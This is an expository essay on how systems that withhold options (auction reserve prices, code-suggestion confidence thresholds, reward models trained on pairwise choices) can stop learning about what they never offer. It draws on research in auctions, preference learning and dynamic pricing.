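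Another way to avoid this mistake is to create two separate markets. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2023) proposes that an advertising platform split each buyer's budget between the two markets and run different rules in each, so that bids adjust to the rules of their own market. This comes close to the ideal test, but the platform again learns about the new rules only from bids made under them.

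### Simulations and loose bounds

The proven bounds are too loose to be much use in practice. Values lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is no help. With ten bidders and ε = 0.001, the 2017 bound exceeds 1 until the seller has more than 54 million bids. If the constant in the formula for the ideal test is about 1, the guaranteed error is smaller than that of the ideal test only when ε is below roughly one in two million.

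Chawla and colleagues ran simulations with values drawn from a hump-shaped distribution centered on 0.5. They set ε to 0.001 and varied the number of bidders from 2 to 512 and the number of bids from 10 to 100,000. In one design, the seller almost always sells one item fewer than there are bidders and wants to know what selling a single item would earn. With 8 bidders and 1,000 bids, the average error was about 0.0035 per bidder, compared with a theoretical bound of 182. The true revenue is about 0.088 per bidder, so the estimate was typically off by 4 percent. An ideal test would have had about one bid from the single-item auction.

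They write that the estimator worked quite well even with 10 bids, which seems generous for this design. With 8 bidders, the average error from 10 bids was 0.068, more than three quarters of the amount to be estimated.

Running the new auction more often did not always reduce the error. When the seller's usual auction was the uniform stair and the new one sold a single item, reducing the new auction's share lowered the error until that share reached about 10 percent. Bids in the uniform-stair auction are so well spread out that they are better evidence about the single-item auction than its own bids are.

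The method failed in one design, where the seller always sells one item fewer than there are bidders, without any mixing. Bidders with high values are then almost certain to win and hardly respond to competition from each other, but their competition determines the revenue from selling a single item. The weights on the highest bids therefore become enormous. With ten bidders and 8 million bids, the average error was in the hundreds of billions.

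Truncation solved this problem. The truncated estimator rounds the lowest bids down to zero and the highest up to the largest bid observed. This introduces a small bias but prevents a few extreme bids from dominating the result. In the same case, its average error was about 0.0004. The proofs all use truncation, but the main simulations left it out because it requires far more bids than bidders, typically at least 25n², and makes little difference when the mixture contains some of the auction in question.

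### When bidders ignore small chances

These results, like the earlier example of an all-pay auction with 100 bidders, depend on people responding exactly to very small chances. Chawla and colleagues argue that advertisers can observe the overall effect of a change and adapt to it, even though they are almost never told about experiments. This is plausible if the seller runs B half the time, but much less so if B comes up once in a thousand auctions.

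Suppose a seller uses an all-pay auction to sell seven items to eight bidders 999 times out of 1,000, and sells only one item the remaining time. A bidder with a higher value than 90 percent of buyers is almost certain to win one of the seven items, so almost all of their incentive to bid more than someone with a slightly lower value comes from the rare auction. If all the bidders ignored that auction, the formula would estimate this bidder's value at about 0.2 percent of its true size. Collecting more bids would not fix the error, because the formula would still wrongly assume that bidders respond to the rare auction. The logarithm in the 2017 bound depends on these small responses, so I expect it to be the least robust part of the theory.

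The theory also does not fully match the markets that inspired it. The error bounds in *Mechanism Redesign* are for all-pay auctions, which are rare in practice. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not apply directly to the payment rule in Google's search auctions, under which an advertiser's price per click depends on the next bid down.

### The cost of dropping the reserve and the cost of mixing

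Giving up the reserve price costs revenue in every auction, while mixing costs revenue only in the share ε of auctions where the seller departs from their best guess. The cost of giving up the reserve depends mainly on competition. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) calculates what the best reserve is worth when values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table combines its figures with the revenue of the best rank-based auction. The advertising examples have as many places as bidders, and each place gets 70 percent as many clicks as the one above it.

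| Auction | Revenue with the best reserve | Best rank-based revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, 2 bidders | 0.417 | 0.333 | 20% |
| One item, 6 bidders | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.3% |
| One item, 10 bidders | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.01% |
| Advertising places, 2 bidders | 0.475 | 0.333 | 30% |
| Advertising places, 6 bidders | 1.176 | 1.084 | 8% |

For a single item, the reserve makes a difference only if at most one bidder has a value above it, which is very unlikely with ten bidders. The reserve matters more when there are several advertising places to fill, because bidders compete less for each. With six bidders, a seller who dropped the reserve and filled every place would earn only 0.812. Showing just the top three advertisements recovers most of the loss.

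Real markets can be less competitive than the number of bidders suggests. In a field experiment at a large publisher, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found that reserve prices raised revenue by 35 percent compared with a reserve of zero. Dropping the reserve prices would have cost that publisher about a quarter of its revenue, which seems a lot to pay for better data.

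A rank-based auction earns nothing with a single buyer, because there is nobody to rank the buyer against. The seller can still learn by mixing in other prices, and the only cost is the revenue lost on those trials. In world A, a price of p earns (0.5 − p)² less than the best price of 0.5, so a trial at 0.49 costs 0.0001, one at 0.4 costs 0.01, and one at 0.1 costs 0.16. Small departures lose little because the revenue curve is flat near its peak. If the seller tries 0.4 once every 20 days, a year of trials costs about 0.18 in world A. Charging 0.5 after the market has changed to world B costs 0.15 every day, so the year of trials pays for itself if it reveals the change two days sooner.

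### Yahoo!'s experiment with reserve prices

In 2008, Yahoo! tested the theory of optimal reserves on its search advertising, where every keyword had a reserve of 10 cents per click. Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe how the company estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for 461,648 keywords. The data did not include advertisers with values below 10 cents, so the company assumed that values followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, and used it to infer how many were missing. The median estimate of the best reserve was 20 cents, and for a tenth of keywords the estimate was 72 cents or more.

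For most keywords, the company set the reserve at a randomly chosen point 40, 50 or 60 percent of the way from 10 cents to the estimated optimum. A keyword with an estimated optimum of 37 cents got a reserve of 20.8, 23.5 or 26.2 cents. Five percent of keywords kept the old reserve as a control group.

Afterward, the average page showed almost one fewer advertisement. In the 2009 working paper, revenue rose 13 percent compared with the control group, but leaving out a single keyword reduced this to about 8 percent. After adjusting for changes in how often people searched for each keyword, Ostrovsky and Schwarz put the gain at 2.7 percent. They have since revised these estimates. The gain was about 10 percent for keywords with few advertisers and 2.5 percent for those with many, which fits the theory. But revenue fell 9 percent on keywords with an estimated optimal reserve below 20 cents,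 where the reserve changed little and errors in the model mattered more.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz give several reasons for staying below the estimated optimum. The company wanted to be careful with an untested theory, and setting the reserve too high can cost considerably more than setting it too low. In a simulation of a typical keyword with six bidders, a reserve halfway to the optimum earned 96 percent of the maximum revenue, compared with 86 percent at 10 cents. The only reason related to learning was that the company wanted to see how different reserve levels affected revenue, so it assigned the three percentages at random. It found no systematic difference between them, because the revenue curve was so flat that the lower reserves sacrificed little revenue and their effects were hard to distinguish.

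None of these reasons was about keeping low bidders in the data. Chawla and colleagues point out that reserves below the optimum help with this anyway, because the seller sees bids on both sides of the optimum. They describe Yahoo!'s reserves as slightly smaller than the optimum, although 23.5 cents is well short of 37. The new reserves hid more advertisers than the old reserve of 10 cents had. With a reserve of 23.5 cents, the company could no longer tell from its bids how much it would earn with a reserve of 15.

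## What choices among a system's offers can identify

The auction result carries over to AI systems that learn from users' choices if five premises hold:

1. Choices are informative only about the options the system offered.
2. A system that pursues its objective keeps withholding some options.
3. No other evidence reaches the withheld options.
4. A little exploration, which means offering an option partly for what the response will teach, fills the gap cheaply.
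5. People choose in the way the system's model of them assumes.

If the first three are true, a system can be wrong about an option it never offers and be unable to detect the error. The fourth makes it worthwhile to offer such options occasionally, and the fifth lets the system interpret the responses.

Chawla and colleagues argue for the auction versions of some of these premises. They assume the other two, that bids are the seller's only evidence and that bidders respond as well as they can to each other. The versions about AI systems extend their argument, so each needs its own support.

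### Missing people and missing options

An auction can be compared to an AI system in two ways. The first treats users as bidders. Someone who expects little from an assistant doesn't open it, so the system observes no choices from them, just as an auction receives no bid from a buyer who values the item below the reserve price.

The other matches low values to withheld options. The system estimates how good each possible answer would be and offers only those it rates above a threshold, so answers rated lower never appear in the data. This threshold acts as the reserve price, much like the confidence threshold in Cursor's editor.

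Withheld options matter more here than missing users, because they are missing even when everybody takes part. Paid raters who don't walk away, or a loyal user who makes thousands of choices, still can't react to an answer that the system never shows. Missing users are a real problem too, but a familiar one, and a company can count the people who cancel and ask them why.

We also learn less from a withheld option than from an absent buyer. Buyers know their own values, so those who stay away at least reveal that their values are below the reserve. When an assistant doesn't offer a two-line reply, we learn only that it rates the reply low. That rating may be wrong by any amount, and the reply could be better than everything the assistant offers.

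### An option that nobody has seen

The Bradley–Terry formula belongs to a family called random utility models. In these models, each option has a utility, which is its value to the person choosing, plus some random noise. The person picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose users choose between answers A and B, and pick A 73 percent of the time. The two utilities then differ by about 1. The system never offers a third answer, C, so C's utility does not affect the probability of any recorded choice, and every value fits the records equally well. Suppose B's utility is 0 and A's is 1. If C's were −5, users would almost never pick C over A. If it were 5, they would pick C over A 98 percent of the time.

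A reward model will still score C, because it produces a number for any text. But that score depends on how the model generalizes from A and B, and no one has checked it against a person's reaction to C.

For a larger set of options, it helps to draw a comparison graph, with a dot for each option and a line between any two that people have compared. If users pick A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over D equally often, A's utility is 2 higher than D's. The formula then predicts that 88 percent would pick A over D, even if nobody has compared them. If other users have compared only E and F, and E is 1 higher than F, both could still be far better or far worse than A, B and D. Enough comparisons between B and E would show how all five compare. An option the system never offers has no lines, so users' choices can't show how it compares with the others.

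Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data determine utilities within a connected part of the graph only up to an arbitrary constant. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. Without further assumptions, the comparisons can't show whether an assistant's answers to one prompt are better than its answers to another.

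Estimates from long chains of comparisons are also imprecise. It takes about 500 choices between A and B to estimate a difference of 1 with a typical error of 0.1. If people have compared only neighbors in a chain of ten options, with 500 choices for each pair, the typical error for the difference between the two ends is 0.3.

### What an outside option adds

An outside option is what a person does when they take none of the offers. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets raters reject all the answers they see. Setting the utility of rejecting to zero removes the arbitrary constant. An answer's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often people pick it to how often they reject everything, and a positive utility means that people typically find the answer acceptable. The table below shows two cases that look the same without this option.

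| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Pick A | Pick B | Reject both | A's share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 1 | 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 73% |
| Poor answers | −1 | −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |

Rejections matter most when a system generates many answers and shows the one with the highest score, because that answer can still be unacceptable if all the candidates are bad. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers shown more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. A version that used the rejection data to withhold weak answers reduced such failures by 70 percent.

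Developers sometimes discard this information. Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for cases where neither answer was valid, but its developers removed those cases before training. Removing only some of the rejections also distorts the result. If a developer drops half of them, every estimated utility rises by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, which is enough to make some unacceptable answers look acceptable.

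Rejecting is part of every offer set, so if it has the same utility on every occasion, it also connects the comparison graph. Rho and Lee assume only that its utility is constant within a prompt, since people tolerate more errors in a poem than in a factual answer. Their formula also assumes that the noise in utility is independent across options.

An outside option still doesn't reveal the utility of C. If users reject A and B two thirds of the time, the system has reason to look for something better, but the rejections don't show whether C is better. (What people mean by a refusal is a separate question.)

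### What a pick leaves out

Accepting or rejecting an offer reveals less than making a bid, and so does picking an answer. In *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues (2021) calculate that a seller who can try any price between 0 and 1 needs on the order of 1/ε³ yes-or-no answers to get within ε of the best revenue, compared with 1/ε² observed values. For ε = 0.01, that is a million answers compared with 10,000 values, ignoring constants and logarithms.

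For regular distributions, such as evenly spread values, the two numbers are about the same, so a seller who can vary the price loses little.

The seller also needs some idea of the scale of buyers' values. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows that without one, no finite number of yes-or-no answers can guarantee the seller any useful fraction of the best revenue, even if values follow an exponential distribution. For regular distributions, seeing a single buyer's value removes this obstacle. Choices among an assistant's answers have no natural scale either. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the amount of noise sets the unit of utility, so a user who cares little and one who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can produce the same records.

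Pooling the choices of many people loses more information. An even split between A and B could mean that every user is wavering, that half always prefer A and half always prefer B, or that nobody has a preference and people choose only because they have to. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference but can't distinguish these explanations. An assistant should respond differently to each, for example by learning each user's taste in the second case and asking a question in the third.

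Asking the same people twice identifies lasting disagreement. If a population is evenly split between two fixed, opposite tastes, two strangers disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. If everyone is wavering evenly between the options, a person's two answers also differ half the time. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. The calculation for repeated questions assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first, which is doubtful if they remember it. Repeats are also rare in practice. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes a dataset in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes on AI models, fewer than three each on average.

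Anonymous choices also hide how strongly people prefer one option to another, even when the system offers both. Suppose four fifths of users prefer A by 0.5 units of utility and the rest prefer B by 4.6. Together they pick A half the time, as they would if nobody had a preference, but B is better by about 0.5 on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, when people differ, the average utility of an option cannot in general be learned from anonymous pairwise choices.

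### Valuing an option by its features

Choices can also reveal something about options the system doesn't offer, if those options share features with the ones it does. Suppose an assistant always writes a page, sometimes with a worked example and sometimes with a table, and that the utility of an answer is

u = w₁ × example + w₂ × table + w₃ × short

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Users pick a page with an example over a plain page 73 percent of the time, so w₁ is about 1. They pick a page with a table over a plain page 62 percent of the time, so w₂ is about 0.5.

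The assistant has never offered a page with both features, but such a page differs from a plain page by the sum of two differences that users have already judged. Its utility is therefore 1.5 higher, and about 82 percent of users should pick it over the plain page. The assistant has also never offered a two-line reply. Every answer in the data has the same value for "short", so this feature cancels out of every comparison, and any value of its weight w₃ fits the choices equally well.

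In general, the data determine the utility difference between two options if the difference in their features is a weighted sum of the feature differences between options people have already compared, or in mathematical terms, if it lies in their span. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a standard condition that guarantees this for every pair of options. The condition is that the average of (z · d)² is greater than zero for every nonzero vector z of feature weights, where d is the difference in features between two compared answers. The example fails this condition because the average is zero when z puts weight only on "short".

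The premise that choices are informative only about offered options is therefore too strong. We can learn the value of a page with both an example and a table even though the system withheld that page. But this inference depends on the list of features. An example and a table together may make the page cluttered, and allowing for this requires a fourth feature that is 1 only when both are present. No answer in the data has this feature, so the utility of the page with both is unknown again. The choices fit equally well with or without the fourth feature, so we can't tell from them whether it belongs on the list.

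Reward models for language models typically use thousands of features that the network learned. With enough data, few combinations of these features will be constant across every comparison, but many will barely vary. The utility of a short reply may therefore be identified in theory but very poorly estimated.

### How much coverage is enough

Coverage is the extent to which the options in the data span the options one wants to draw conclusions about. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies incomplete coverage. If the features in the data span the whole space and there are enough prompts, training recovers the true weights exactly. If the features do not span the space, exact recovery is impossible, but the trained model can still be nearly as good as the best one. Its shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the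 square root of the number of prompts, provided that the part of each answer's features outside the span of the data shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of prompts.

This result is less reassuring for a system that withholds options. Li and colleagues assume that utility is linear in the features and that the learner sees an answer's true reward, rather than someone's choice between two answers. Their coverage condition concerns the range of prompts, and it fails if the system never writes short replies to any prompt. More prompts then do nothing to shrink the part of a two-line reply's features that lies outside the data.

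*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a limit in the other direction. In the worst case, any method that learns from a fixed dataset needs more comparisons the less well the data covers the best model's answers. For example, if the model that supplied the answers writes a certain kind of reply once in 10,000 times, it takes about 10,000 answers to see one.

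Pukdee and colleagues measured something similar on real data. They fitted a simple reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on the same general-purpose questions from UltraFeedback. Their connectivity measure shows how well the training comparisons determine differences among the test answers. The margin is the typical gap between the scores of two answers.

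| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with poor connectivity did worst, but both emphasize safety, and a model trained on safety questions might do badly on general ones for other reasons. The comparison also covers only four datasets, and connectivity doesn't explain their whole order, since SHP has the highest connectivity but comes second.

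The same team ran a simulation that is closer to the case of a system that offers only its favorites. They varied how the losing answer in each pair was chosen, from almost always one of the worst to almost always one of the best. Connectivity and accuracy were low at both extremes. A learner can infer little about the other options from comparisons among the best ones, even if it has many such comparisons.

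### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

So far, the calculations have mostly assumed that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when it is not, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choice probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. This average gives more weight to pairs that people compare more often and none to pairs they never compare.

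The offers can therefore affect what a system concludes even about options it has shown many times. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, D, another third rank them B, D, A, and the rest rank them D, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to D, and two thirds prefer D to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the system shows all three pairs equally often, training gives the answers equal scores. If it never shows A and D together, A gets the highest score and D the lowest, and the model predicts that 80 percent of users would pick A over D, when only 33 percent would.

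*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds a related effect when people's tastes differ. Standard training ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of being chosen over each of the others. Changing the alternatives can raise or lower an option's count even if nobody's opinion of that option changes.

More data does not remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that did not follow the formula and trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the choices did follow it. They also warn that the formula may fit badly if people produce the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Meta's raters do something like this when they rewrite a poor reply.

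### Pairs and triples

A person who likes one short answer will probably like others. A system with an accurate model of how tastes correlate could use a person's reactions to the answers it offered to predict their reactions to those it didn't offer. The Bradley–Terry model can't do this, because it assigns everyone the same utilities and treats the noise in each utility as independent.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal these correlations. Suppose an assistant has two short answers and a long one, and users split evenly on every pair. If tastes for the three are independent and equally variable, users who see all three will choose each a third of the time. If people who like one short answer nearly always like the other, the short answers will split the same supporters, and users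 will choose the long answer about half the time. The pairwise results are the same in both cases, so only the three-way choice can distinguish them.

They also prove that choosing the best of three is enough to identify all the averages and correlations, up to the usual arbitrary level and scale. The proof assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution, that no option's utility is redundant given the others, and that the learner can ask about every set of three. Because of this last assumption, triples can help a system predict whether you would like an answer it has shown only to other people, but not one it has shown to nobody.

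The number of choices needed may also be very large. The number required by the guarantee grows with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is a lower bound on the probability of any particular ranking of three options. The number actually needed could be much smaller, but options that people rarely rank highly will still be hard to learn about.

In simulations, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to predict a person's preference between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When the options were equally popular on average but tastes were strongly correlated, a model trained on triples was right 79 percent of the time, while the same kind of model trained on pairs did no better than chance. The gains on real data were modest. On one set of sushi rankings, accuracy was 68 percent with triples, 65 percent with pairs and 66 percent for a model without correlations. On film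 ratings, the model trained on triples did about as well as the one without correlations.

Correlations mattered more for choosing which options to offer. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations suggested fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular, but mostly with the same people. The model trained on triples replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, and more people then found their favorite on the menu. Sea urchin divides opinion and tends to appeal to people who like tuna less.

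### Two worlds, one archive

In the examples of C and the two-line reply, two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, state the general result for language models that draw on someone's diary and messages to discuss a personal decision. If two worlds give the same probabilities for everything in the archive but have different best actions, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

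The bound holds because the records look the same in both worlds, so the method must recommend each action with the same probability in both. If it recommends offering C 70 percent of the time in the world where that is right, it also does so 70 percent of the time in the world where that is wrong. Raising its success rate in one world lowers it in the other, so the two rates can't both be above one half. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same bound for anonymous forced choices.

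The result applies only if the two worlds match in every kind of record the system has. Alpay and Alpay list three things that can distinguish them: reliable statements of what the person wants, interventions, and good reasons to rule out some of the worlds. For an assistant, a statement might be a user's request for shorter answers, and an intervention would be offering a short answer and observing how the user responds. The feature model rules out worlds by assuming that the value of an example and a table together is the sum of their separate values.

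The bound also concerns the worse of the two worlds, which may be very unlikely. An assistant that never insults its users has no data showing that they dislike insults, but it can safely assume they do. Guessing which users want a two-line reply is harder, and if the assistant guesses wrong, its users' choices among one-page answers won't correct the mistake.

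## Why a system that offers its best guess can stop learning

The second premise is that a system pursuing its objective keeps withholding some options. In an auction, this holds even if the seller knows the distribution of buyers' values perfectly, because turning some buyers away makes the others pay more. The buyers turned away would have gained from being served.

An assistant usually withholds suggestions for other reasons. Each one takes time to read, a screen has room for only a few, and some are probably bad. A user who never sees a bad suggestion loses nothing. Even an assistant with perfect knowledge would withhold most of what it could write, and its users would benefit. Users may lose something when an option left out for lack of room is nearly as good as the ones on the screen, and a company that held back good answers to sell a more expensive plan would be acting much like an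 auctioneer. But withholding harms users mainly when the assistant is wrong about an option, and the harm lasts only if nothing corrects the mistake.

### Display thresholds in code editors

Cursor's confidence threshold works much like a reserve price, and GitHub Copilot has used a similar threshold. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot showed nothing. Their best guess is that the score estimated the probability of acceptance.

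Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when to show nothing. To illustrate the idea, Jackson and colleagues suppose that a suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward from showing a suggestion is positive only if p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximizes its reward shows no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

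Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out where the threshold should be if the aim is to save programmers time. A suggestion is worth showing if its probability of acceptance is above

p* = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose there is no wait, and a short suggestion takes 3 seconds to check, 5 to edit and 20 to write by hand. Then p* is 3/(20 − 5), or 20 percent. For a long function that takes 10 seconds to check, 60 to edit and 300 to write, p* is 10/(300 − 60), or about 4 percent. If the function had a 10 percent chance of acceptance, showing it would save 14 seconds on average, but a fixed threshold of 15 percent would hide it. Calculating p* for each suggestion would avoid this, but the times are hard to predict. The team's best model of checking time explained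 only 13 percent of the variation, so they based their filter on the probability of acceptance alone.

They tested the filter on 168,807 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft over two weeks. The table gives their results per 1,000 suggestions.

| | No filter | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Suggestions accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
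| Accept rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted | 0 | 13 | 46 |

The strict filter raises the accept rate by more than two thirds but hides a fifth of the suggestions that programmers had accepted. Mozannar and colleagues estimated the new accept rate at 45.6 percent and expected this to be too high. Their formula subtracts only about 10 of the 46 lost acceptances. We know about those 46 only because Copilot had shown programmers the suggestions. Once such a filter is in use, the company sees the higher accept rate but has no record of what programmers would have done with the hidden suggestions.

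Cursor's published results leave the same question open. Its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28 percent higher accept rate. If programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 38 percent of the new model's 79, which is again about 30. The new model could have reached these figures by dropping 21 suggestions that nobody wanted, or by dropping 10 good suggestions and 11 bad ones and improving 10 of the remaining bad ones enough that programmers accepted them.

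A filter can also perpetuate its own decisions. Mozannar and colleagues' filter sometimes prevents the model from generating a suggestion at all, for example because the programmer has rejected the last 30. This saves computing time, but if the programmer has moved on to a task where suggestions would help, there is not even a hidden suggestion to examine later. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, trained a similar filter on 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. It was right 92 percent of the time on a balanced test set, and one of its most important inputs was the share of suggestions the developer had recently accepted. A developer who rejected many suggestions one week would presumably see fewer afterward, and so have fewer chances to raise that share.

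Cursor's method leaves some room for correction because it relies on randomness. Training lets the model vary its behavior and then makes well-rewarded behavior more likely, so the model may still occasionally show a suggestion with an estimated 20 percent chance of acceptance. At 400 million requests a day, a kind of suggestion shown once in a million requests would appear 400 times a day. But training also makes these suggestions rarer as the evidence against them grows, so how much Cursor can still learn about them depends on how much randomness it keeps.

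### How learning stops

Incomplete learning means settling permanently on a wrong belief because one's own actions produce no evidence against it. Suppose users accept 60 percent of an assistant's long answers and would accept 80 percent of its short ones. The assistant tries one short answer and the user rejects it, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. The assistant now estimates that users accept no short answers. If it is greedy, meaning that it always chooses the option with the highest estimate, it will never write a short answer again, so the estimate will never change. Underestimates can last in this way, whereas overrating short answers would have led the assistant to offer more of them, and users' rejections would have corrected the mistake.

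Economists and operations researchers have studied this problem most closely for sellers who set prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, consider a seller who offers each customer a price p between 0.5 and 1.5 and knows that one of two formulas gives the probability of a sale:

- Sensitive customers: 1.4 − 0.9p
- Insensitive customers: 0.8 − 0.3p

The best price is 0.78 for sensitive customers and 1.33 for insensitive ones. At a price of 1, the probability of a sale is 0.5 in both cases, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for either formula. Harrison and colleagues call this an uninformative price.

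The seller updates their belief after every customer and charges the price that earns the most on average given that belief. If they think there is a two-thirds chance that customers are insensitive, that price is exactly 1, and they will keep charging it forever. They know that 1 is only the best compromise between the two formulas. It earns 0.50 per customer, whereas the right price would earn 0.54 or 0.53, depending on which formula is true.

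Sellers who start with other beliefs can get stuck at two thirds too. As the belief approaches two thirds, the price approaches 1, so the seller learns less from each response and the belief changes less. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can never jump past two thirds. If customers are insensitive, a seller who starts at even odds is certain to get stuck, because the belief would have to pass two thirds to reach the truth. If customers are sensitive, the seller gets stuck half the time. In simulations that started at even odds, the average loss over 500 customers equaled the revenue from 27 customers at the best price, and it kept growing at a steady rate.

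Small changes to the seller's behavior solve the problem. If the seller never charges a price within 0.2 of the uninformative one, the total loss levels off at about 7 customers' worth of revenue. If the seller instead charges a test price of 0.5 whenever their belief comes within 0.3 of two thirds, they lose about 4 customers' worth of revenue over 2,000 customers.

A greedy seller does not always get stuck. Harrison and colleagues also give an example with S-shaped demand curves, in which the best compromise price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief passes 54 percent. The jump skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller soon learns the truth. In the earlier example of worlds A and B, a seller who gave world B a 1 percent chance would earn the most by charging about 0.49 instead of 0.50. Sales at that price differ between the two worlds, so the seller would eventually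 learn which one it is in. Only a seller who was certain of world A would charge 0.50 forever. A seller could easily be that certain after learning the market thoroughly before it changed, if it did not consider that the market might change.

Even a seller with the best possible long-term plan may stop learning before it finds out the truth. Harrison and colleagues describe a 1984 result by McLennan, who showed that this can happen when the seller values future revenue less than present revenue. Finding out the truth can then cost the seller more now than it is worth later.

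### How much to experiment

Sellers rarely know that one of two formulas is correct. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but the seller doesn't know the line's height or slope. A common approach is to fit a line to past sales, charge the price that would be best if the line were correct, and repeat. The seller can stop learning this way too, because the slope is hard to estimate when prices hardly vary.

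Keskin and Zeevi prove that even the best method must lose some revenue while it learns, and that its worst-case loss over T customers grows at least as fast as the square root of T. If the seller already knows the demand at one price, for example because they have charged it for years, the minimum loss grows only as the logarithm of T. The seller then only has to learn the slope of the demand curve, and any price other than the old one provides evidence about it. Their later paper, *Chasing Demand*, allows demand to drift, with a limit on the total change.

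| Seller's situation | Loss grows like | Increase from 10,000 to 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Knows demand at one price | log T | 1.5 times |
| Knows neither height nor slope | √T | 10 times |
| Demand drifts | T^(2/3) | 22 times |
| Stops learning at a wrong price | T | 100 times |

When demand is fixed, a seller can keep lost revenue close to the minimum by experimenting less and less. One method uses two test prices, each about √t times among the first t customers. Together, the tests involve 2 percent of the first 10,000 customers but only 0.2 percent of the first million. Another method keeps each price a certain distance from the average of past prices and gradually reduces that distance. A seller who experiments on a fixed share of customers forever does badly in the long run, because they keep losing revenue on tests that teach them nothing new.

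A seller needs to experiment more when demand drifts. In one version of the later method, a seller planning for a million customers tests prices on 1 percent of them and discards test results more than 40,000 customers old. Keskin and Zeevi find that sudden jumps in demand cost the seller less than gradual drift. The seller can detect a jump and start learning again, but many small changes can add up before any test would reveal them.

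When the seller knows how much demand will change, the recommended gap between tests is proportional to the cube root of T/B, where B measures the total change. In a market that keeps changing at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to T, so the gap stays constant. This supports the fixed mixing rate that Chawla and colleagues propose, but only for a market that keeps changing.

A seller learns something about the same demand curve from every price it charges, except an uninformative one. An assistant that withholds an option has a harder problem in this respect, because it may learn nothing about how users would respond to short answers by giving them long ones.

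### When users' variety is enough

Greedy systems can also learn without experimenting if the people they serve are varied enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies systems that choose an option for each person based on that person's characteristics. For example, suppose an assistant writes either short or long answers, and users' experience x ranges from −1 for beginners to 1 for experts. Short answers are worth x to a user, and long ones −x. The assistant correctly models both values as multiples of x but has to estimate the multiples. Unless its two estimates are equal, it will give one kind of answer to every user above 0 and the other kind to every user below 0. Both kinds therefore reach many users, whose reactions correct the estimates.

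Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options, a greedy system learns about as fast as the best methods that experiment. Their main condition, covariate diversity, is that for every vector u,

the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)] is at least λ₀ > 0

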